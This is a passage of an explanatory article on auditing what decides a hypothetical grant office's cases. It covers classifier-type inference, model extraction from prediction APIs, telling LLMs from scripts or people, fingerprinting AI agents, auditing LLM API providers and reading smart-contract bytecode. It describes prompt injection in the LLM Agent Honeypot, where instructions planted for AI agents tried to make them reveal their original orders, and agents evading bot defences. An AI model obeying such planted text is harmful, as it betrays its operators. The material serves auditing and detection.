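The method mistook one tree in 25 for a network and one network in 25 for a tree, so it separates the two much better than the headline figure suggests. Most of the other errors also make sense. It labelled five trees as MARS, which builds its formula from pieces that start or stop at thresholds on single inputs, much like a tree's tests. It labelled six of the eight misidentified networks as linear models, which were also the networks' neighbours in the 2020 taxonomy.

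This result is uncertain, because one error in 25 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The method also identified fewer than half of the trees correctly, and a verdict of "tree" or "ensemble" was right in only 29 of 52 cases, because the method gave those labels to classifiers from other families too. If the auditor already knows that the office runs either a tree or a network, the method is 12 times as likely to return "tree" for a tree as for a network. Without that knowledge, a verdict of "tree" is right only about half the time.

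The set-up also favoured the method, since each surrogate used the same algorithm as the black box of its family. A real office might have built its tree with CART while the auditor's surrogate uses C5.0, and according to the taxonomy those two don't behave much alike. Sending more random queries did not help, according to an appendix.

### Better queries and fuller answers

Older research on neural networks suggests that better queries may help even if extra random ones don't. For *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh and colleagues built 11,282 classifiers that read handwritten digits, varying 12 attributes that included the number of layers, the training algorithm and the portion of the data used to train each one. They trained a meta-model on 5,000 of the networks, then tested how well it could infer the attributes of 1,000 others from their outputs on 100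 images.

The meta-model got 73.4% of the networks' attributes right when they returned a probability for every digit, but only 39.5% when they returned just the most likely digit, barely above the 34.9% expected by chance. Accurate networks nearly always agree on the top digit, so it reveals little about how they were built. Guessing the type of system used by an office that returns only "pay" or "refuse" is at least as hard, because there are two possible answers instead of ten.

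Carefully designed queries recovered much of the loss. Oh and colleagues used their own networks to construct images that networks with a given attribute would tend to classify as one digit and networks without it as another. One attribute was max-pooling, a step that shrinks the image between layers. Even with only the top digit returned, they could correctly tell whether a network used max-pooling in 94.8% of cases from a single designed image, compared with 58.8% from a hundred ordinary images.

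Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, also find that the choice of queries matters when inferring properties of generative models. In their analysis, the upper bound on the probability of doing no better than chance shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, at a rate that depends on how well the queries discriminate. This is consistent with the disappointing results in the appendix of *Cracking black-box models*, since a thousand more random applications add very little if most of them are obvious refusals under any model.

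Every candidate in the digit study was a neural network, so the study didn't test whether the meta-model could tell a network from another kind of system. The meta-model also learned from networks trained on the same data as its targets, which an outsider would rarely have. *DREAM* (2023) and its later version, *DREAM* (2024), remove the need for that data by looking for features of the outputs that stay the same across subject areas, but they still predict the attributes of networks.

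Recognising a particular model is easier than recognising a model's type. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) took 35 published image classifiers and made over a thousand variants by compressing, retraining or otherwise modifying them. If the tester already holds the model inside the black box, querying it with a few ordinary photographs is often enough to identify it, and many of the networks took fewer than three queries. The method works only for models the tester has, or their close relatives. Maho and colleagues concede that an operator can defeat it by training an accurate model from scratch, but they assume that the operator lacks the data, skill or computing power to do so. That assumption is reasonable for large image networks, but a grant office with thousands of old applications could train its own small classifier on a laptop in minutes.

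### Finding a cut-off in 14 queries

An auditor with one specific suspicion can skip the statistics and look for the thresholds directly. To find the grant's income cut-off, the auditor takes a parent with a fixed rent and changes nothing but the income. The office pays at 0 and refuses at 10,000, so the cut-off is somewhere between. The auditor tries the middle, 5,000, and gets a refusal, which rules out the upper half. Then it goes on like this:

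2,500 refuse, 1,250 pay, 1,875 refuse, 1,562 refuse, 1,406 pay, 1,484 pay, 1,523 refuse, 1,503 refuse, 1,493 pay, 1,498 pay, 1,500 refuse, 1,499 pay.

After 13 queries, counting the one at 5,000, the search finds that the office pays at 1,499 and refuses at 1,500. It never needs more than 14, because each query halves the number of possible positions, which starts at 10,000, and 2^14 is 16,384. If the form accepts cents, seven more queries locate the cut-off to the cent.

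The search is reliable only if the decision changes at a single income. It would not detect a system that pays below 1,500, refuses up to 3,000 and pays again up to 4,000, so a careful auditor also tries some incomes in between.

A cut-off of exactly 1,500 suggests that a person chose it, since people like round numbers, while one of 1,487.50 suggests that a decision tree learned it by taking the midpoint between two past cases. Roundness is a decent clue because if a learned cut-off were equally likely to be any whole number from 1,451 to 1,550, it would be 1,500 one time in a hundred.

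But if the caseworkers behind the records followed a limit of 1,500, a learned cut-off tends to fall near that figure. The more records there are, the narrower the gap between the incomes of paid and refused applicants, and the closer the learned cut-off comes to the written one. So the clue is weakest where the office had plenty of consistent data. A data scientist may also round a learned cut-off to make the tree easier to explain.

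A threshold that isn't a round number can also come from a written rule. A monthly limit of 1,487.50, for example, could be an annual limit of 17,850 divided by 12, or 85% of a reference wage of 1,750. Limits that rise with inflation also seldom stay round for long.

Several cut-offs together are better evidence of a classifier's type than one. A written policy would normally apply the same 1,500 cut-off to parents and to childless tenants. A tree-learning algorithm may fit each branch to different records, and could end up with 1,493 for parents and 1,511 for childless tenants. Such a difference would be hard to explain as a policy, though an office that had amended its rules over the years might produce one.

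### Recovering the whole model

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used searches like this one to copy entire models, which they had trained themselves on commercial services from Amazon and BigML. They were studying theft, but an auditor can use the same techniques. The services returned a *confidence value* with each answer, usually a probability, which made the models much easier to copy.

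If the grant office published its classifier's probabilities, four queries would be enough to recover the formula. The score is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of "pay":

| Income | Child | Rent | Probability of "pay" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no | 0 | 88.1% | 2 |
| 1,100 | no | 0 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 1,000 | no | 500 | 98.2% | 4 |

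An extra 100 of income lowers the score by 1, so the weight on income is −0.01. A child adds 3, and 500 of rent adds 2, or 0.004 per unit. The first row then gives a constant of 12. A fifth query checks the formula, which predicts 93.1% for a parent with an income of 1,520 and a rent of 700. If the office returns a different figure, the formula is wrong, and the guess that this is logistic regression is probably wrong too. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for two-class models of this kind, one more than the number of inputs, and their copies matched the originals on every case they tested.

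Trees need a different method, because a tree gives the same confidence to everyone who reaches the same leaf. This pattern can also help reveal that a model is a tree. Raising the income from 1,100 to 1,101 moves the classifier's probability from 73.1% to 72.9%, while a tree's confidence stays exactly the same until the income crosses a cut-off, and then jumps. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify each leaf. Starting from a random case, they varied one input at a time to find where the confidence changed, which gave the leaf's boundaries, and then moved on to the neighbouring leaves. They recovered a 26-leaf credit-scoring tree exactly with 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when they also left some fields blank, which BigML allowed.

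A decision tree is harder to copy when different leaves share a tag. One tree for a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags, and without blank fields in the queries, the copy matched it on just 86% of random inputs. An office that answers only "pay" or "refuse" has two tags for the whole tree. If the auditor starts from a parent with an income of 1,450 and varies the rent, the decision stays the same because the child already qualifies the parent. The rent test stays hidden until the auditor unticks the box for children. A tree with four leaves is small enough to explore by hand, but Tramèr and colleagues did not try to extract trees from bare decisions. For linear models, bare decisions raised the number of queries about fiftyfold, to some 2,050. For neural networks, they used 108,200 queries on average and still matched only 98% to 99% of cases.

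More recent work recovers more complicated models when the service reveals more information. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) exactly reconstructs random forests when each answer comes with a counterfactual, meaning a nearby input that would have received a different decision. If a refusal letter tells a parent on 1,520 "you would have been paid at 1,499", one query reveals what the search above took 13 queries to find.

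Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that, when the type of model is unknown, an investigator can run each extraction method in turn and check whether any of the copies predicts the answers to new queries. They used this approach to work out details of Amazon's models that its documentation left out. It is similar to comparing surrogates of different types, except that the extraction methods draw on more knowledge of how each type works. Even a perfect copy doesn't establish which mechanism the original uses.

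Amazon's service also shows how visible clues can mislead. Its model was logistic regression, but by default the service sorted each numeric input into bands holding equal numbers of training cases and gave each band its own weight. The model's probabilities therefore stayed flat and then jumped, like a tree's. Crossing a given band boundary always changes the logistic model's log-odds by the same amount, whereas in a tree the effect of crossing a cut-off can depend on the other inputs, so an auditor who sees the probabilities can still look for that difference.

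### Written rules, hybrids and disguises

All eleven families in *Cracking black-box models* are learned models. The meta-model had no label for a handwritten rule, an LLM or a hybrid, and no "none of these" option, so it would probably label the grant script a tree and an official's points system a linear model. Those labels could be reasonable descriptions of the decisions, but they don't show whether a person wrote the logic or an algorithm learned it. Applicants and courts often want to know this, and only indirect clues, such as round thresholds, help to answer it.

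An auditor's guess about a hybrid system may depend on how the auditor writes the test applications. An LLM might, for example, read letters and pass the figures to a script. If the letters state income, children and rent plainly, the decisions will always show the script's straight boundaries and round cut-offs. The LLM affects the decision only when a letter leaves something to interpret, such as whether to count a child who stays at weekends.

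The study also used black boxes that nobody had tried to disguise. An office that wanted its neural network to look like a rulebook could round every income and rent down to a multiple of 100 before feeding them to the network. All the edges would then run parallel to the axes, and every cut-off would be a round number. The auditor couldn't treat the rounding as evidence of bad faith, because many offices record income in bands for ordinary administrative reasons.

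## How can a language model be told from a script or a person?

Guessing a classifier's type from "pay" and "refuse" is hard partly because each answer carries so little information. A chatbot gives an outsider more evidence because it answers in sentences, takes a measurable time to do so, and has to respond to whatever people type. If the grant office added a chatbot to its website and called it an "AI adviser", the answers could come from a keyword script, an LLM or a caseworker at a keyboard. US prosecutors allege that people did most of the work behind Nate's "AI".

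### Rephrasing and repeating a question

Rewording a question can help distinguish a keyword script from an LLM or a person. For example, an applicant might ask, "Can I get the grant if my child stays with me at weekends?" and be told that the office pays people who have a child and a monthly income below 1,500. A script, an LLM or a caseworker could have sent that reply. He then asks again without the word "child", typing, "My lad's at mine Friday to Sunday, otherwise he's with his mum." A keyword script with no entry for "lad" sends its stock apology and a menu of topics. An LLM replies about weekend custody, because its training text contained many ways of mentioning a son. A caseworker would also understand him.

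He then asks about a case that nobody at the office foresaw. He pays part of his rent by clearing snow for the landlord, and wants to know what figure to enter. A script may match the word "rent" and return the 700 threshold, but it has no reply that covers the snow clearing. An LLM or a caseworker will discuss whether the work counts as rent.

Neither probe is foolproof. Some chatbots use a small trained classifier to sort each message into a topic, then send a prewritten reply for that topic. Such a bot can handle "lad" even though it can't compose a sentence. It will often answer quite different questions with the same paragraph, word for word. But an office that worries about wrong advice may restrict an LLM to approved paragraphs, and caseworkers often paste from templates, so a canned reply rules out very little. A fresh, apt reply to an odd question is more informative because it rules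 out a plain script.

Another test is to repeat a question in new chats. An LLM usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so it tends to give the same content in different words. A simple script sends identical text every time. Some scripts choose at random among several prepared wordings, but if there are five, 20 repeats have a 94% chance of producing them all, and nothing new appears after that. An LLM is usually still producing new sentences at the hundredth repeat.

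Identical replies are weaker evidence, because the operator can switch off the random choice or store old replies for reuse. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) mentions that Fireworks AI, a commercial LLM provider, disclosed "semantic caching", which returns a stored reply when a new question closely resembles an earlier one. An LLM behind such a cache can look like a script whether a question is repeated or reworded.

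Asking the adviser what it is doesn't tell you much either, because a script, an LLM and a caseworker can all follow an instruction to answer "I'm the office's virtual assistant".

### How well people judge from conversation

Many people would skip these probes and judge from ordinary conversation. The Turing test measures how well that works. In its three-party form, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which one is the person. If the machine is indistinguishable from people, judges will pick it half the time.

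Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test on models from 2024 and early 2025, with five-minute chats. Nearly 500 people took part across their experiments, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, which gives these results:

| System | Told to play a human character? | Picked as the human |
|---|---|---|
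| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

ELIZA, a keyword script from the 1960s, did about as well as the LLM GPT-4o at passing for human, although the two work in almost entirely different ways. A judge's impression of humanness therefore can't separate a script from an LLM. It can separate an LLM from a person only if the operator hasn't asked the LLM to pose as one. A page of such instructions raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without any change to the model.

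People also mistake other people for machines. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which each judge had a single conversation and decided whether the other party was human. Judges accepted real humans as human only 67% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4 and 22% for ELIZA. If the grant office employs a caseworker who writes stiffly and sticks to the rules, many applicants will report that they spoke to a bot.

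In a May 2026 test reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people question a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, for at least three rounds each. They expected Finnish to be harder for an LLM than English because it makes up far less of the training data and its spoken form differs a good deal from the written one. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

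The judges also gave a reason for their guess after each of the 178 rounds. When they judged by style, such as slang or a missing comma, wrong guesses outnumbered right ones by 35 percentage points. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but the LLM wrote it fluently. When they judged by memories, tastes and feelings, right guesses outnumbered wrong ones by 14 points. The margin rose to 29 points when they probed for known weaknesses of LLMs, but there were only 24 such rounds, so it could be luck. Half the judges started with style, the least accurate of these approaches.

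The set-up removed some cues that an applicant would have. The judges saw both answers at the same time, so they couldn't compare response times, and the LLM was instructed to match the length of the human's answer. The operator of a real chatbot might not hide these cues.

### Instructions in the material it reads

An LLM receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and may follow an instruction it finds in a document. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. A script can't follow such an instruction, because it only looks for the words and fields its author listed. A person can read the planted instruction but will usually find it odd and ignore it.

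Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used this difference to look for LLMs among hackers. A *honeypot* is a decoy server that records whoever attacks it. Theirs ran for about three months from late 2024, under ten internet addresses in various countries. They planted instructions aimed at LLMs in its welcome message, the output of common commands and some files. If a visitor followed the first instruction, it received a second one meant to make it disclose its original orders. The server recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, and Reworr and Volkov identified eight possible LLM agents among them, about one in a million.

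Following a planted instruction is strong evidence against a plain script, but ignoring one is only weak evidence for a script or a person. That evidence has become weaker since 2024 because developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to look for other methods. The eight agents counted are therefore only those that complied, and others may have gone unnoticed.

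At the grant office, the equivalent would be a harmless request placed in an attachment to an application. A reply that complies would show that whatever processed the attachment can read and follow English, but that could still be a puzzled caseworker who did as the request asked. An applicant who tries this on a live application risks looking like a cheat, so the test is better left to an auditor who has permission.

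### Response time

A visitor that follows a planted instruction is unlikely to be a script, and a fast response can then rule out a person. Reworr and Volkov's own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically responded within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. One honeypot visitor followed the instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, which fits an LLM. Another complied but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect that it was a person.

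Response time alone would not have singled out the LLMs, since most of the bots that attacked the server also responded in under 1.7 seconds.

For a chatbot, comparing the delays of short and long replies is more informative than measuring a single delay. An LLM generates its reply piece by piece, so 300 words take longer than 30. A script sends a prepared text of either length in the same fraction of a second. A person who types 40 words a minute needs three minutes for 120 words, so a reply of that length that arrives after four seconds was not typed in that time, though a person may have pasted it.

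Operators can control response time more easily than any other signal. One line of code can delay a scripted reply by a few seconds and show a typing indicator. Caching can make an LLM reply almost instantly, a busy server can slow a script down, and some LLMs generate a long stretch of hidden reasoning before a short answer. A reply that arrives faster than a person could type it is good evidence that the sender isn't a person, but a slow reply could come from a person, a script or an LLM.

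### Typing and pointer movement

The owner of a web page can record how each visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer, though an applicant can't see how the office's adviser types. These records can help the office if applicants send AI agents to fill in its form. They can also help an auditor if the office's system looks things up online. For example, an application could link to a page about the applicant's flat that the auditor runs, and the auditor could record what opens it.

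Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website to make such recordings for *FP-Agent*. Seven browsing agents (LLMs that operate a web browser) each made 1,000 visits, split between booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

The differences were large. None of the agents moved the pointer between clicks; it jumped straight to each target, whereas the students' pointers left continuous curved trails. Three agents pasted their text. Three others pressed keys, with average gaps of between 1 and 10 milliseconds, far shorter than any student's. The students typed in an irregular rhythm and often pressed one key before releasing the last. From 50 such measurements, a trained classifier told the seven agents and the students apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into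 one figure, and 1 is perfect.)

The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. Adding details of the visitor's browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts, brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. Those details alone scored only 0.82, because agents that run on the same kind of computer can look identical.

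Undergraduates are also a narrow sample of people. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability produces no pointer movements, and someone with a password manager can fill in fields without typing. A site that blocked visitors on these signs alone would shut out some of the people a hardship grant is meant to reach.

It's less clear that these traces distinguish an LLM from other kinds of automation. One agent, Skyvern, left an average of 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes, and Wang and colleagues found a programmed gap of 10 milliseconds in its source code. A person had set that gap in the *harness*, the ordinary software that wraps an LLM and carries out its actions, so a scripted bot that used the same typing code would have the same rhythm. The study compared agents only with people, so it doesn't show how often a scripted bot would be mistaken for an LLM.

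Two studies from June 2026 did include older bots. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared six agents with people and with three traditional crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically. They recorded the timing of requests, how each visitor set up its encrypted connection, which technical headers it sent and how it behaved on the page. Some pages contained traps. One button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, so a visitor that used it without hovering must have read the page's code. A decision tree using four features identified every type of visitor correctly, but after only three requests its F1 score was just above 0.6.

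Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, used only what a single request reveals about the connection and the browser, not the visitor's behaviour. They sent 12 tools, from simple download programs to six LLM agents, to nine sites with various defences. Some agents got past every defence, but all six differed measurably from people and from one another. Attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot. Skyvern is a likely example from Wang and colleagues' data. It replaced its computer's real screen size and time zone with fixed values, in a combination no other visitor had.

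Most of the agents in these results weren't trying to pass for people. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race, and developers could add curved pointer trails and irregular typing. Commercial defences may also be less effective than laboratory methods. Cloudflare's free bot protection stopped only one of their seven agents, Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and probably identifies itself as a bot.

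### Which model is driving?

The harness makes it harder to identify the particular LLM. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 LLMs in the same harness and recorded their clicks, scrolls and pauses on Wikipedia and Amazon. Since everything else was the same, differences in these traces had to come from the models. A classifier identified the easiest model with an F1 score of 0.96 and the hardest with 0.45, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Pauses were the most useful clue. Adding random delays disrupted the classifier, but retraining it on delayed traces largely restored its performance.

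The classifier trained on one harness did hardly better than chance when the same models ran in a second. Training on both harnesses brought the average back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An observer who has never seen a combination of model and harness may therefore get a confident answer that is little better than a guess. Recognising that a model was not among the known ones was also difficult. When the model that had been easiest to recognise was left off the list, attempts to flag it as unknown did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

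A model's wording seems to stay recognisable across different harnesses better than its clicking does. In November 2026 Pasquini and colleagues published a decoy service that appears to hold valuable credentials and requires visitors to fill in a written record before it releases them. Different LLMs fill in this record with different phrases, layouts and details. The service also asks for the model's name, as part of what looks like a normal connection procedure. They picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using the stated name where it looked valid and the writing style otherwise. They tested the style classifier on harnesses or types of task that were not in its training data. When they told six of the models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the style still helped to identify the models.

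They identified the harness separately, from behaviour such as how long it waits before abandoning a slow request. They picked the correct harness out of four candidates in 92% of runs.

The grant office's adviser is easier to identify than a hacker's agent, because anyone can question it directly. LLMmap, an earlier method by Pasquini and others, sends a chat application a handful of selected questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that it is over 95% accurate across 42 model versions. Like the classifiers in the previous section, LLMmap can only choose from the models on its list.

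### Does the service run the model it names?

Suppose the office does name its model, and its website says that the adviser runs Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has published, on a hosting company's servers. The host might save money by running a smaller model or a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits, and the office may not know.

An auditor can download Meta's weights and run a *reference copy* to compare with the system being audited. A single answer from each proves nothing, because an LLM's answers vary even when the model is the same. The auditor needs a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

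Here is a miniature version, with one question and four invented three-word answers:

- Reference copy: "yes you qualify", "yes you do"
- Service: "you do qualify", "you may qualify"

The auditor counts the positions at which two answers have the same word. The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. Across the two sides there are four possible pairs, with 1, 1, 0 and 0 matches, an average of 0.5. The test statistic adds the two within-side averages and subtracts twice the cross-side average:

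2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3

If both sides ran the same model, answers from different sides would on average be as alike as answers from the same side, and the statistic would be close to zero. To see whether 3 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sides and recalculates. Four answers can be split into two pairs in three ways. The real split gives 3, and the other two each give −1.5. The real split would score highest one time in three by chance, so four answers are too few to show that the models differ.

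Gao and colleagues used the same statistic to compare texts character by character, with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each model. With Llama 3.1 8B (eight billion weights) as the reference, the test detected a switch to an unrelated model every time and a switch to the larger 70B version in 75% of trials. It also detected a coarse 4-bit copy every time, but it flagged a finer 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the test's allowed false-alarm rate of 5%.

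They then audited 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's services and three of Amazon's failed, while all those of Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, as the paper discloses.)

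A failed test shows a difference but not its cause. One of Perplexity's services was about as far from the published Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 is, but the samples suggest that its answers were merely less varied, which a changed sampling setting could also explain. The cause can even be trivial. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied Gao and colleagues' test to a service running Mistral, and the test detected a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and the detection rate fell to 21% once they restored it.

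Zhu and colleagues also worried that a dishonest provider would recognise ten identical queries in a row as an audit and send only those to the genuine model. Their test sends each prompt to the service only once and does the repetition on the reference copy:

1. The auditor picks 100 ordinary prompts and gets one answer to each from the service and 100 from the reference copy.
2. The reference copy scores every answer by how unexpected its words are. At each point in a text, an LLM ranks all possible next words by likelihood, and the score averages the logarithm of the ranks of the words that actually came next.
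3. For each prompt, the auditor notes where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers, from least to most unexpected.

If the service runs the same model, each answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that order, so about 10 of the 100 answers should land in the most unexpected tenth. If 30 do, chance is not a credible explanation. The actual test checks how the answers are spread across the whole order, not just one tenth of it.

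Zhu and colleagues imitated a cheating provider by sending a share of the traffic to a substitute model. They varied that share from none to all and averaged the detection rates. The average was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit copies of three models, better than Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of queries. For 8-bit copies of two of the models, it was about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

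Their best results, averages of 86% to 90%, came when the service ran the right model with hidden instructions to ignore its safety rules. This helps anyone looking for tampering, but it makes the grant office's adviser harder to check. The adviser presumably has instructions too, including the grant policy, and they change its answers. A genuine Llama with the office's instructions could easily fail a comparison with a Llama that has none. Besides the weights, the auditor needs the instructions and the sampling settings, which only the office or its supplier can provide.

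### When there is no reference copy

The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish the weights of their leading models, so nobody outside those companies can run a reference copy. That rules out Zhu and colleagues' test, which needs the model's internal rankings of words. Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples of text, which an auditor can collect from the maker's own service. The auditor can then compare a reseller's "Claude" with Anthropic's, or Anthropic's Claude today with Anthropic's Claude last month. The second comparison could have detected the unannounced change that Simpson and colleagues noticed in spring 2026, though it would not have shown what had changed.

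Neither comparison can show whether the maker itself is supplying the model it names. If a company had sold a smaller model under a famous name from the first day, its old and new answers would match, and an honest reseller's answers would match them too. Methods such as LLMmap have the same limitation, because they learn to recognise a closed model from whatever its maker supplies under that name. A model that an office has retrained on its own case files is similarly hard to check, since no one else has a copy to compare. A cryptographic proof of which model ran would solve this problem, but the provider would have to cooperate.

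### The system that talks and the system that decides

Even if the auditor establishes that the adviser is an LLM, and specifically Llama 3.1 with known instructions, the applicant whose son is with him on weekends still doesn't know what will decide his case. The LLM may only chat with him, or it may fill in the form for him, enter "child: yes", and pass the form to the four-line script. It may also write a summary for a caseworker, or decide the case itself. His conversation could be word for word the same whichever of these it does.

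A form with three boxes and a stock refusal can also look entirely scripted even if an LLM makes the decision. When DOGE used ChatGPT to sort humanities grants, the official whose name was on the letters didn't know it had been used, so no exchange with him would have revealed it.

Signals of this kind describe only the component that produced them, as Skyvern's typing rhythm described its harness. To learn how the decision is made, the auditor has to vary the applications and compare the decisions. The auditor can, for example, send many pairs of letters that state identical facts, with one letter in each pair written fluently and the other clumsily. If the clumsy letters fail more often than chance would explain, something that reads prose is affecting the outcome. It could be a caseworker or an LLM, and the LLM may only have misread the rent and passed the wrong figure to a script that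 made the decision.

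## What does a smart contract reveal about who or what decides?

If the grant office moved its rule onto a blockchain, outsiders would no longer have to infer the rule from conversations or test applications. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, every contract has a public address, and anyone can download the *bytecode* stored there, the low-level instructions the network's computers execute. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025) notes that most blockchains have no way to hide bytecode. Even if a contract deletes itself, the transaction that created it stays on record.

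The blockchain also records every transaction sent to the contract. Suppose the contract has a payment function that takes income, children and rent, applies the office's test and releases the money. The transaction for our applicant then publicly records 1,450, "no" and 720. Anyone can load the state of the blockchain from just before the transaction, run the same bytecode on those three values, and get the same payment amount. But few people who apply for a hardship grant want their income to be permanently public. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that blockchains don't provide confidentiality by themselves.

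An auditor can also copy the blockchain to a private computer and send the copied contract any number of invented applications. Yang and colleagues tested their own attacks on contracts this way. The office can't detect these queries, so the auditor doesn't need to disguise them. The script that follows the policy for 10,000 queries and then changes would also be much harder to hide, because it would have to keep its count in the contract's public storage, and the instructions that read the count would be in the bytecode. A list of auditors who get special treatment would be harder to hide for the same reason.

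### Matching the source code to the bytecode

Bytecode is hard to read, so some developers publish the source code, usually in Solidity. Readers then need to check that this source produced the bytecode at the address, and *Verifying smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains how. The method works because the same source and compiler settings always produce the same bytecode.

1. The developer gives a verification service the source files and the compiler settings.
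2. The service compiles them.
3. It fetches the bytecode from the contract's address.
4. It compares the two, and if they match, it publishes the source as "verified".

This check ignores names and comments, because they don't affect the instructions. If someone renamed `hasChild` to `isVeteran`, the grant contract would compile to the same instructions, and readers of the source would get the policy wrong. To prevent this, the Solidity compiler normally ends the bytecode with a fingerprint of the source files, which changes if even one letter in them changes. The verification service Sourcify reports an "exact match" if both the instructions and the fingerprints agree, and a "match" if only the instructions do. Etherscan, the most widely used service, doesn't compare the fingerprints.

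Verified source code can also contain mistakes. If the office had typed 150 instead of 1,500, the source would still verify, and the contract would refuse nearly everyone.

*SCDBench* (Qin, Song and Gervais, 2026) reports that more than 99% of the contracts on Ethereum have no verified source. But Yang and colleagues found that only about 15% of the 50,000 most active contracts are closed-source. Both figures can be right, because many contracts are copies or are hardly used. *Proxion* (2024) found about 1.5 million contracts of one type with no published source and no past transactions. An office that did not publish the source of a heavily used grant contract would therefore be departing from common practice.

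### Reading a contract without its source

Even without the source code, an outsider could probably find the grant's thresholds in the contract's bytecode. Bytecode usually appears in base 16, where 1,500 is 05DC and 700 is 02BC. An instruction that loads 05DC next to a "less than" comparison reveals the income limit without any queries, whereas the search described earlier needed 13.

Compilation removes function names, but callers still choose a function by its *selector*, four bytes computed from the function's name and input types. Public lists give likely names for common selectors. These names are not certain because different functions can have the same selector. For example, *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions that `burn(uint256)` and `collate_propagate_storage(bytes16)` share one.

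Larger contracts are much harder to read. Qin and colleagues gave LLMs the bytecode of 600 real contracts and asked for Solidity source that behaves the same way. Even with one chance to repair code that did not compile, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, fully succeeded with 42 contracts, 33 of them from the easiest third. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.3-Codex produced code that compiled for 90% of the contracts, but only 28% of the functions behaved like the originals in every test. Plausible source code from an LLM is therefore poor evidence of what a contract does, unless the auditor tests it against the original contract on the same inputs.

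Some developers deliberately obscure their bytecode, for instance by having the contract calculate which instruction to jump to next. Ethereum limits this trick by requiring bytecode to mark every permitted destination. Yang and colleagues' tool lists the marked destinations and rewrites each hidden jump as an explicit choice among them. It then uses the contract's past transactions as starting points for exploring the code.

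### Who can replace the logic?

Developers commonly get around the immutability that *Verifying smart contracts* attributes to contracts by giving users the address of a *proxy*, a contract that holds the money and the records but not the rule. The proxy stores the address of a second contract, the *logic contract*, and every call to the proxy runs the logic contract's code on the proxy's data.

To lower the income limit to 1,400, the office would deploy a new logic contract and overwrite the stored address. Applicants would still use the same proxy, with the same balance, but it would reject the application from our applicant, whose income is 1,450.

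In *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025) examined all 50.8 million contracts deployed by September 2022. They found that 14.2% were proxies and estimated that about a third of those, or roughly one in 20 of all contracts, were upgradeable. The other proxies always forward to the same logic contract. Wang, He and colleagues identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, and only a tenth had ever switched to new logic.

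Special powers are more common in contracts that hold more money. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), at least 70 of the 500 contracts with the most ether, Ethereum's currency, give an account administrative powers, such as pausing the contract, replacing its code or withdrawing funds. In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues examined 129 "layer-2" projects, which process transactions more cheaply and post the results to Ethereum. About 86% allowed instant upgrades, giving users no time to withdraw their money first.

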